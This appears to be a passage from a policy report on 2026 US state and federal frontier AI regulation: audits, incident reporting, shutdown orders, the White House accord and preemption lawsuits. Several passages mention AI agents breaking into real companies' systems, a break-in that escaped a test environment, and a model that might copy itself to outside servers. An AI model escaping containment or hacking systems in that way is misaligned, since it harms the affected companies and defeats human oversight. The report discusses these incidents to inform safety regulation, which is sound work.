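**Baseline standards** would be the largest change to what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's "light-touch approach". If the state set a minimum standard, a developer could fully follow its own framework and still break the law.

Legislators would have to decide which companies must meet the standards. The governor's office refers to "all AI companies", but the questions in the order were mainly about large frontier developers. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include even a two-person startup. The obvious alternative is to use SB 53's thresholds, although these can miss well-funded startups.

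States would also have to decide who writes the standards. In California, the Government Operations Agency already handles IVOs. A proposed ballot initiative would instead create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate large companies that do substantial AI research in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on costs. An independent commission would be harder for a governor to pressure, but it would start with no staff and have to recruit scarce specialists.

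Under the proposal, outsiders would test a model during training, before release, and once customers are using it. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment, shows why testing before release matters.

Auditors would need more independence for this than they have now. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR described being "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs to keep working with them. The report suggests that state officials consider assigning the auditors themselves, which would remove much of that pressure. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) found that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

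The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. This seems a poor way to fund it. If ten developers each paid auditors $5 million a year, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $5 million in total, which is little for a large computing cluster. The surcharge would also make each additional test more expensive.

A 48-hour deadline for incident reports would move California from the slowest of the three states to the fastest. The wider definition of an incident matters more, because the state interpreted the current one as excluding the Hugging Face break-in.

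The report proposes requiring developers to prove that they can turn a model off, as SB 1047 would have done. It also proposes letting the state order a shutdown, a power that SB 1047 did not give to any agency.

Accounts differ on when officials could use this power. CalMatters describes it as a backup for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The governor's office mentions only an emergency. If a statute required a refusal first, officials would have to make a demand and wait for an answer, perhaps while the model was causing harm.

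Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs its successors. The worry is that each model builds a better one, progress speeds up, and people can no longer understand or control the result. Ziosi and coauthors had also urged California to prepare for it.

A cap would be hard to define. The governor's office describes a model that "can design its own successor without human input". Suppose AI agents propose, program and run 95 percent of a lab's experiments, and one engineer approves each day's batch in ten minutes. A cap using those words might not apply, because the engineer has provided human input even though the agents are doing nearly all the research. A cap on the share of work done by AI would avoid that problem but might forbid ordinary programming tools.

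The proposed disclosure rule is a more practical first step. If a developer reported that AI-run experiments had grown from 10 to 60 percent of its research computing in a year, officials would see the trend before they had to set a limit. They would still need a common rule for counting, since an experiment that a person designs and an AI runs could be counted either way.

### Support, objections and timing

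Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to work quickly with the legislature. He wants to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to Lost Coast Outpost, which would cover two of the main proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) also quotes him as saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", which suggests he supports independent testing. But he has not publicly committed to every recommendation, and a cap on self-improving AI will probably be the hardest to pass.

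Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and a former leader of Newsom's working group, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. His statement did not endorse giving the state power to shut down Claude. OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 did not include shutdown orders either.

Safety groups were more enthusiastic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged Newsom and the legislature to act at once. The governor's office gathered and published this praise, so it is not evidence of general opinion. Bullock also said the report included a "ban" on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's summary describes a power to cap it, which might never be used.

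The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had criticized the emphasis of the September order. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the debate but argued that the most immediate harms come from biased automated decisions, in hiring for example, and not from "rogue super-intelligence". The group is right about hiring, and none of the main recommendations would do much about it. But by September, AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems, so loss of control was no longer only hypothetical.

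President Trump opposes this general direction. Kuang reports that Trump called the industry's own appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, released the recommendations in Washington and presented them as a model for the country. His political interest is a reason to read his office's summaries carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the proposals would work.

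Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. A bill passed in an ordinary session in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, though a two-thirds vote could make it effective immediately. A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after that session ends. This is why AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, asked Newsom to call a special session, which he had himself suggested in September.

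### Bills in other states

Elsewhere, legislators have mostly proposed versions of the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million on computing in a year, including at least $5 million on a single model. They would have to publish a safety protocol and reports on their risk assessments, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could sue over violations. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

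In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold proposed a bill modeled on SB 1047, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. It would require developers to test models for critical harms and be able to shut the models down, and the attorney general would oversee compliance. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to a required safety standard, but it has not passed either.

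Utah's House Bill 286, sponsored by Representative Doug Fiefia, was closer to SB 53. It would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children, and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader, saying it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

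Fiefia and most Utah legislators are Republicans, so a warning from a Republican White House probably carried more weight there than it would have in California or New York. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because Finegold's bill also stalled in Massachusetts, where the legislature is heavily Democratic. California also has more leverage than these states because most of the leading developers are based there.

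### Can a state write a usable safety test?

Biology shows how even a sensible test can make a bad rule.

Suppose California barred the release of any model that raised novices' success rate on a harmless laboratory exercise by more than 10 percentage points compared with a search engine. In a trial with 50 volunteers in each group, 15 succeed with the model (30 percent) and 10 succeed with a search engine (20 percent), a measured increase of exactly 10 points.

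With groups that small, chance alone could produce much of the difference. The standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically vary if the tester repeated the trial with new volunteers, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 17 points either way. The true effect could range from a 7-point fall to a 27-point rise, so the trial can't show whether the model is above or below the limit. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 volunteers in each group. Recruiting and supervising more than 1,100 people could take months, and by then the developer might have a newer model.

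The state would also have to choose the 10-point limit, and no scientific result determines it. The acceptable amount of extra help depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many they might kill. Officials could still choose a number, as they do for pollutants and speed limits, but they would have less evidence.

Hacking tests are cheaper and faster because a computer can run the whole attack and record whether it succeeded. But a model that can find a way into a network can also help the owner find and fix the weakness. Banning models with that ability would deny it to defenders too, so a standard would have to rely on tests of the released product with its safeguards on, including how easily a user could get around them.

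These difficulties are a stronger argument against writing particular tests and pass marks into a statute than against standards in general. The legislature could require adequate testing and let an agency set the details by regulation, which the agency can revise without a new law. The November recommendations would allow this, since the state's standards would refer to national and international ones. The agency would still need staff who understood the subject, and developers would lobby it over every revision.

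Some rules don't depend on unsettled science. California could require developers to disconnect a test environment from the internet before giving a model hacking tasks, to keep logs that the model can't alter, and to have people watching who can stop the run. An inspector could check each of these in an afternoon. Such rules would have addressed the Hugging Face break-in more directly than any measure of the models' capabilities, and they look like the best place for the state to start.

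### What would it take to order a shutdown?

A state's power to shut down a model depends more on who controls the model than on where it runs. Suppose a San Francisco company runs a model on rented servers in Virginia and Ireland. California can't send inspectors to Ireland, but it has jurisdiction over the company and can order it to stop the model everywhere. The company can then end the running copies and cancel the passwords and keys that customers use to access the model. If a cloud provider also sells access, the company would need a contract that lets it cut off those customers too. A developer that had never practiced a shutdown might discover a forgotten copy during an emergency, which is a good reason for the proposed duty to demonstrate a shutdown in advance.

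The order becomes much weaker once copies leave the developer's control. It cannot delete weights that other people have already downloaded. If a thief has stolen the weights, or a model has copied itself to an outside server, somebody has to find the machine and then persuade or compel its owner to switch it off. That would require legislation with something like SB 1047's customer checks for large computing providers, and even that would not reach a provider abroad with no business in California.

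To use a shutdown power, officials also have to know that something is wrong. Agents can do a great deal of damage in the 48 hours a developer would have to file a report. If hacking goes unnoticed for months, the power is of no use until someone detects the hacking. The power would be more useful if California also required developers to monitor their models, as OpenAI proposed in August.

A shutdown can also do harm, because hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model. An official who acted on a false alarm would interrupt all of them at once. Officials would need intermediate steps, such as ordering a company to disconnect a model from the internet or to stop it from running programs while still letting it answer questions. A statute would have to name the official who can give the order, set the evidence required, and let the company challenge the order in court within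 days. Because an order from California could cut off customers in Ohio, it would also face the constitutional objections that opponents already raise against milder state AI laws.

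## What testing and reporting does federal policy ask for?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an AI developer to test a frontier model or report the results. The executive branch asks for testing through agreements with developers, a review program run by security agencies, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump. A developer can decline all of these without breaking a law, although the government has other powers that make refusing risky. The only general duty to report test results to the federal government came from an order by President Biden and lasted less than 15 months.

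### The reporting rule that Biden issued and Trump revoked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting rule covered companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A second threshold, a thousand times lower, covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the state laws probably miss. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department:

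- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected that work;
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them from being stolen;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do something harmful.

The rule did not set a passing score or let officials stop a release, and the reports did not go to the public.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. One section allows the government to demand information from companies, and anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics thought it a stretch to use a law about defense supplies to collect reports on commercial software. No court settled whether this use was legal before the order ended.

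In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the regulation. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, in which he called existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation".

### What CAISI can and can't do

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. The center tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI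 made agreements in May 2026.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give CAISI access to a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen.

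But CAISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, order a developer to fix it, delay its release or fine the developer. NIST presents the agreements as a route to "voluntary product improvements", so a company could ignore a finding and release the model anyway.

CAISI is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress started asking why. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings the industry dislikes, while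 others think it could bring CAISI more influence and money.

The lack of published reports also affects the states. If a developer mentions CAISI's tests in its transparency report, readers can't check the company's summary against the federal report.

### The 30-day review before release

On June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order creating a separate review program. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, set out the steps:

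1. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and decides which are "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
3. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", chosen in collaboration with the government, before everyone else.

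PPC Land describes the order as reviving the safety review that Trump had abolished. In one way the program goes further, because it gives officials the model itself, where Biden's rule required only information. That is also far more than the states get, which is mostly documents. But joining is voluntary, and the test for a covered model concerns hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking might never qualify.

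The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi and colleagues find no penalty for companies that do not participate, but warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

The administration finished the framework in August but has kept the details secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the text had not been released. It was still unpublished a month later, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect Britain's AISI, which tests many of the same models. Under the order, agencies share results with the developer only "as appropriate", and WSGR Data Advisor points out that a developer has few ways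 to contest a designation.

### Is the review really voluntary?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a binding instruction to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

The department relied on export controls, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that they apply. Someone who sends a prompt gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. Under existing rules, potential access to a technology generally doesn't count as receiving it. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the directive.

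On June 26 OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this sequence of events as, in effect, a license. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the list of open questions.

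"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government the model, held back its release on request, and launched it widely after officials agreed. But a real licensing system would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, and it would need statutory authority. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without that authority, which may be why the order disclaims creating one.

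This federal attention did not prevent the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed it thirteen days after the reported approval. A test can show officials how well a model hacks without showing whether the developer's own test environment can contain it.

### The White House accord

The rogue-model incidents led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document dated September 29, 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI business is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

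According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
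3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3, the companies met with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed to the dates below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

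| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027, as an aim |

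The accord's audit provisions are in some ways more ambitious than those of any state law. The outside auditor is supposed to judge whether the safeguards work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it promised. The Illinois audit requirement also begins a year later.

The dates are easier to meet than they look, though, because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028, and still have met the deadline. The "minimum internal standards" also appear to be the companies' own. The auditors report to the company's board, and there is no published commitment to show their findings to the government or the public.

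### What happens if a signatory doesn't comply?

The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. In November the AP found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The December meeting added dates but no announced inspections. Officials could still criticize a company that broke its word, or deny it contracts, but they would be using their discretion, not enforcing the accord.

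The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer power because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include making a public safety promise and not keeping it. A signatory that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would take a much greater legal risk than one that missed the deadline and admitted it.

The FTC is already using this power to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Ruiz reported on October 1 in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* that the agency had confirmed a probe. Later that month, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs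 its models.

A court can enforce the FTC's demands, so the companies can't refuse them as they could refuse CAISI. But the agency is investigating past conduct under a general law, and it has no AI safety standard to apply. If it proves a violation, it can order a company to change its behavior. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, though breaking the resulting order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against either company.

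State law could make parts of the accord binding. If a large developer writes the accord's controls into its frontier AI framework, California can enforce them under SB 53, so the company's lawyers might prefer to leave them out. Leaving them out could become harder over time, because frameworks must address accepted industry practice, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards that could become part of that practice.

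### Federal requests and state duties compared

| Subject | Federal policy | State laws | What could serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI and the NSA-led program test models if the developer agrees | The developer chooses its tests and must follow its own framework | A summary of the federal test in the transparency report |
| Disclosure | No duty to publish | Published frameworks and transparency reports | The accord's internal standards, included in the framework |
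| Incidents | No general duty to report AI safety incidents | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Nothing yet; possibly a future federal report |
| Audits | Six companies promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | One audit with a section for each purpose |
| Penalties | None for declining a test or breaking the accord; the FTC can pursue deception | Up to $1 million for a first violation; up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | Not applicable |

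An auditor hired under the accord could also do the Illinois audit if it met that state's rules on competence and independence. It would have to determine both whether the controls work and whether the company complied with the act. Because the Illinois report becomes public in redacted form, a company that wanted to keep the findings about its controls private would probably ask for two reports.

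Federal test results are harder to reuse, because a developer would have to redact any classified findings.

### When a state would accept a federal report

All three state laws anticipate that Washington might one day require similar reports, and try to spare companies from filing twice.

Under SB 53, Cal OES can adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to address catastrophic risk and has incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, California's. A developer that tells Cal OES it intends to follow the federal standard complies with California's incident rules as long as it meets that standard. Failing to meet it violates California law.

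Because guidance documents are included, California could end up enforcing voluntary federal guidance. Suppose CAISI published voluntary guidance asking developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Cal OES approved it. A developer that chose to follow the guidance in place of California's rule, and then reported a week late, could face a California penalty even though it had broken no federal law.

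New York's clause also covers only incident reports, but DIGIT would still get a copy of each federal filing. Cal OES, however, could approve a federal rule and then not receive a report directly when an incident happens in San Francisco, so it would need a separate agreement with the federal agency to get those reports.

The 72-hour guidance in the example would not satisfy Illinois's clause, which covers the whole act and requires equally strict outside audits, so the developer would still have to file in Illinois.

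No current federal policy appears to meet California's requirements. The accord has no incident-reporting standard, and its audits have no deadline or penalty. The June framework is secret, and its known purpose is early access to models. The administration also has little reason to write a rule that would satisfy California, since Trump's December 2025 order told agencies to challenge state AI laws.

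### Is Washington better placed to run the tests?

The federal government is probably better placed than the states to test models for weapons and hacking risks. An evaluator may need classified information to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct, and few state officials or private auditors have the clearance to see it. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so its staff can recognize a dangerous hacking ability that a state emergency agency might miss.

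The federal government is also building new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published in October to help government agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry. The James Madison Institute argues for voluntary testing through CAISI, with companies sharing significantly more capable models a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and the institute fears that any mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool for whoever held power.

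CAISI has the expertise to test models, but its budget limits how much testing it can do. A reliable biology test might need a trial with more than 1,100 volunteers, which would cost $2.2 million at $2,000 a person. Testing one model this way once would take over a fifth of CAISI's yearly budget.

The federal government's advantage over the states is also mainly in testing. A state doesn't need classified knowledge to make a company publish its safety plan, to fine it for lying, or to protect an employee who reports a danger.

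### Are voluntary promises enough?

Voluntary cooperation has achieved a good deal. Most leading US developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models, and the administration responded to Mythos in about two months, faster than most legislatures could have acted. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

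Voluntary review works least well when a company has the most to lose by taking part. Suppose two rivals are about to release similar models. If only one accepts a 30-day federal review, it may lose customers to the other. The developer that most needs outside testing may therefore be the most likely to skip a voluntary review. A binding rule would delay both companies equally.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't tell who took part or what the government found. Twenty-eight groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source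 developers at a disadvantage.

Making a request mandatory by executive order alone would not be enough. Trump ended Biden's binding reporting rule with a signature, and a future president could drop the June program and the accord just as easily. A statute would last longer and could also limit the government's own power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic had neither protection when it received the Commerce Department's secret letter in June.

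## Can state mandates be overridden without an act of Congress?

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. A federal agency can override a state law only where Congress has given it the authority, and a court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, told agencies to try both routes. A year later, no known agency publication or filing under the order has changed developers' duties under the California, New York or Illinois frontier AI laws. The more serious threat to those laws is a court ruling that requiring developers to publish opinions about catastrophic risk violates their free-speech rights.

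### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Preemption can happen in several ways:

- Express preemption: Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so Texas can't cap the fare from Dallas to Houston.
- Conflict preemption: a company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal rules made generic drugs carry the same label as the brand-name version, while state law called for a stronger warning. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules prevailed.
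- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room. States can't set their own radiation safety standards for nuclear reactors, although in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants for economic reasons.

The frontier laws don't fit any of these descriptions. Congress has passed no statute that bars them or regulates the same subject. Federal testing is voluntary, so a company can cooperate with CAISI and still obey state law. A state could create a conflict by requiring a developer to publish the results of a classified federal test, but all three laws allow redactions to protect national security.

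An executive order alone can't override state law, because a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to do so. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican citizens they had sentenced to death. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state. Proskauer's *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* accordingly advises that Trump's order has no immediate effect on existing AI laws.

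The administration has also asked Congress for help. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) notes that the administration's March 2026 framework proposed a national standard that would preempt some state AI laws. This proposal suggests that the order did not preempt those laws on its own.

### What the December 2025 order has produced

Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado's law on AI discrimination. It also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that make developers disclose or report information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment", according to Morrison Foerster (2025). This part of the order comes closest to describing SB 53 and the laws that followed it.

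The Justice Department acted first, announcing an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, mainly to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The department has since joined a suit against the Colorado law. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that in August it also filed in support of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. Neither case concerns a frontier safety law.

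In November the department formed another AI group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The group focuses mainly on people who misuse AI.

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a review of state AI laws by March 11, 2026, and refer the "onerous" ones to the task force. It had not done so by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and no list appears to have come out since. The delay matters because the order tied other steps to the list.

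One of these is funding. The order directed Commerce to deny some federal broadband money to states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allows. The money is what remains in a rural internet program after states have paid to build the networks. It came to about $20 billion and was still on hold in June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The official in charge promised guidance that summer. By September, the agency was saying that more guidance would not come soon, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

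California accepted its broadband funding in November but disputed the conditions. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the rules the state insisted on keeping were about net neutrality and a telephone company's duty to serve everyone in its area. No state appears to have lost money over a frontier AI law.

If Commerce withheld money, a state could argue that Congress never made AI policy a condition of the program. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but said such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Testing AI models for chemical weapons risks is harder to connect to rural internet service than drunk driving is to highways.

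A threat can still influence legislators even if a court would reject it. But New York finished the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315 after Trump signed the order.

### What the FCC and FTC can do

The order's assignment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the one most likely to affect the frontier laws. It asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in December 2025 that the agency would start a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The FCC's 90-day deadline runs from the Commerce Department's review, so it has no firm date while the list from that review is missing. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard.

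The FCC would have trouble defending an attempt to preempt state AI laws. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, and a company that trains a model isn't obviously providing either. In comments on an earlier FCC inquiry, the attorneys general of California and other states argued that preempting these laws would go far beyond the agency's authority.

States have a useful precedent in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not bar states from regulating internet service after the agency had disclaimed its own authority to do so. By the same reasoning, if the FCC can't regulate AI developers, it couldn't bar states from regulating them.

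The FTC was assigned to explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. It released a proposed policy statement in July, almost four months late. The FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on the proposal (FTC, 2026) and does not appear to have issued a final version.

The FTC bases its argument on its power over deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company might deceive customers if it secretly steers a model toward aims they didn't ask for, and that obeying a state law would not excuse the deception. The FTC then reasons that federal law implicitly preempts a state law that requires such deception.

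The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. Congress passed the ban on deceptive practices in 1938 and has left states to regulate consumer protection alongside it ever since, which also weakens the FTC's case. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. It gives companies the FTC's reading of the law, which a judge is free to reject.

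The theory fits the frontier laws poorly because they don't require a model to give particular answers. If a developer's framework commits it to making its model refuse questions about nerve agents, the refusal may frustrate a user, but the company isn't secretly steering anyone, because it has published the policy. Arnold & Porter also thinks state transparency and risk-management rules can arguably coexist with honest disclosure. The FTC could still argue that a state law is an obstacle to federal aims, but that would be a weak argument against a law that mainly requires more disclosure.

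### xAI's lawsuits

xAI has sued over at least three state AI laws. None of them is a frontier safety law.

| | California AB 2013 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Minnesota HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law does | Makes developers publish a summary of their training data | Requires reasonable care to prevent AI discrimination | Bans AI "nudification" tools |
| Suit filed | December 29, 2025 | April 9, 2026 | July 27, 2026 |
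| Main claims | Free speech, trade secrets, Fourteenth Amendment | Free speech, interstate commerce, due process, equal protection | Free speech |
| Result so far | Injunction denied; appeal filed | Enforcement paused; no known ruling on the merits | Injunction denied; appeal filed |

xAI's own conduct suggests that it found SB 53 easier to live with than the training-data law. It revised its safety framework the day after it sued over AB 2013. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so the companies with the most obvious standing to challenge the law may not want to.

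The Colorado case is the furthest the administration has gone against a state AI law in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims in xAI's complaint. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

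The department bases its argument on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. Colorado's original law required companies to guard against outputs that led to worse results for one group, even unintentionally. The department argues that this pushes companies to treat people differently by race or sex to even out the results. It also challenges an exemption for systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

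That argument doesn't clearly apply to the frontier laws, which don't mention race or sex and don't require developers to compare results between groups. The laws do treat companies differently according to computing power and revenue. But courts uphold ordinary economic distinctions if the legislature could have had any rational reason for them, such as sparing smaller companies the cost of a framework.

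The difference also affects how the Justice Department can challenge a state law in court. A federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private suits that allege discrimination by race, sex, religion or national origin. To challenge SB 53, the department would need some other basis for joining a private suit, or it would have to file its own suit against California.

The Colorado case is still undecided. On April 27 a magistrate judge shielded violations from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order also suspended the other deadlines (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Jenner & Block describes the pause as an agreement not to enforce the law against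 xAI and warns that other companies still have to watch the case.

Colorado has since replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the state would hold a hearing on its proposed rules on October 26 and that enforcement was still on hold. xAI had agreed to wait for the rules before seeking an injunction, with 28 days to file (HR Dive, 2026). The company has therefore gained months of relief without a judge deciding whether the law is constitutional.

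In the Minnesota case, xAI sued almost three months after the governor signed the ban and days before it took effect. The judge refused an injunction mainly because of that delay and didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A developer that sued this month to stop the New York and Illinois laws from taking effect would have waited longer, since both governors had signed by July. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow the Minnesota ruling, but they usually consider delay too.

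### Do the laws burden interstate commerce?

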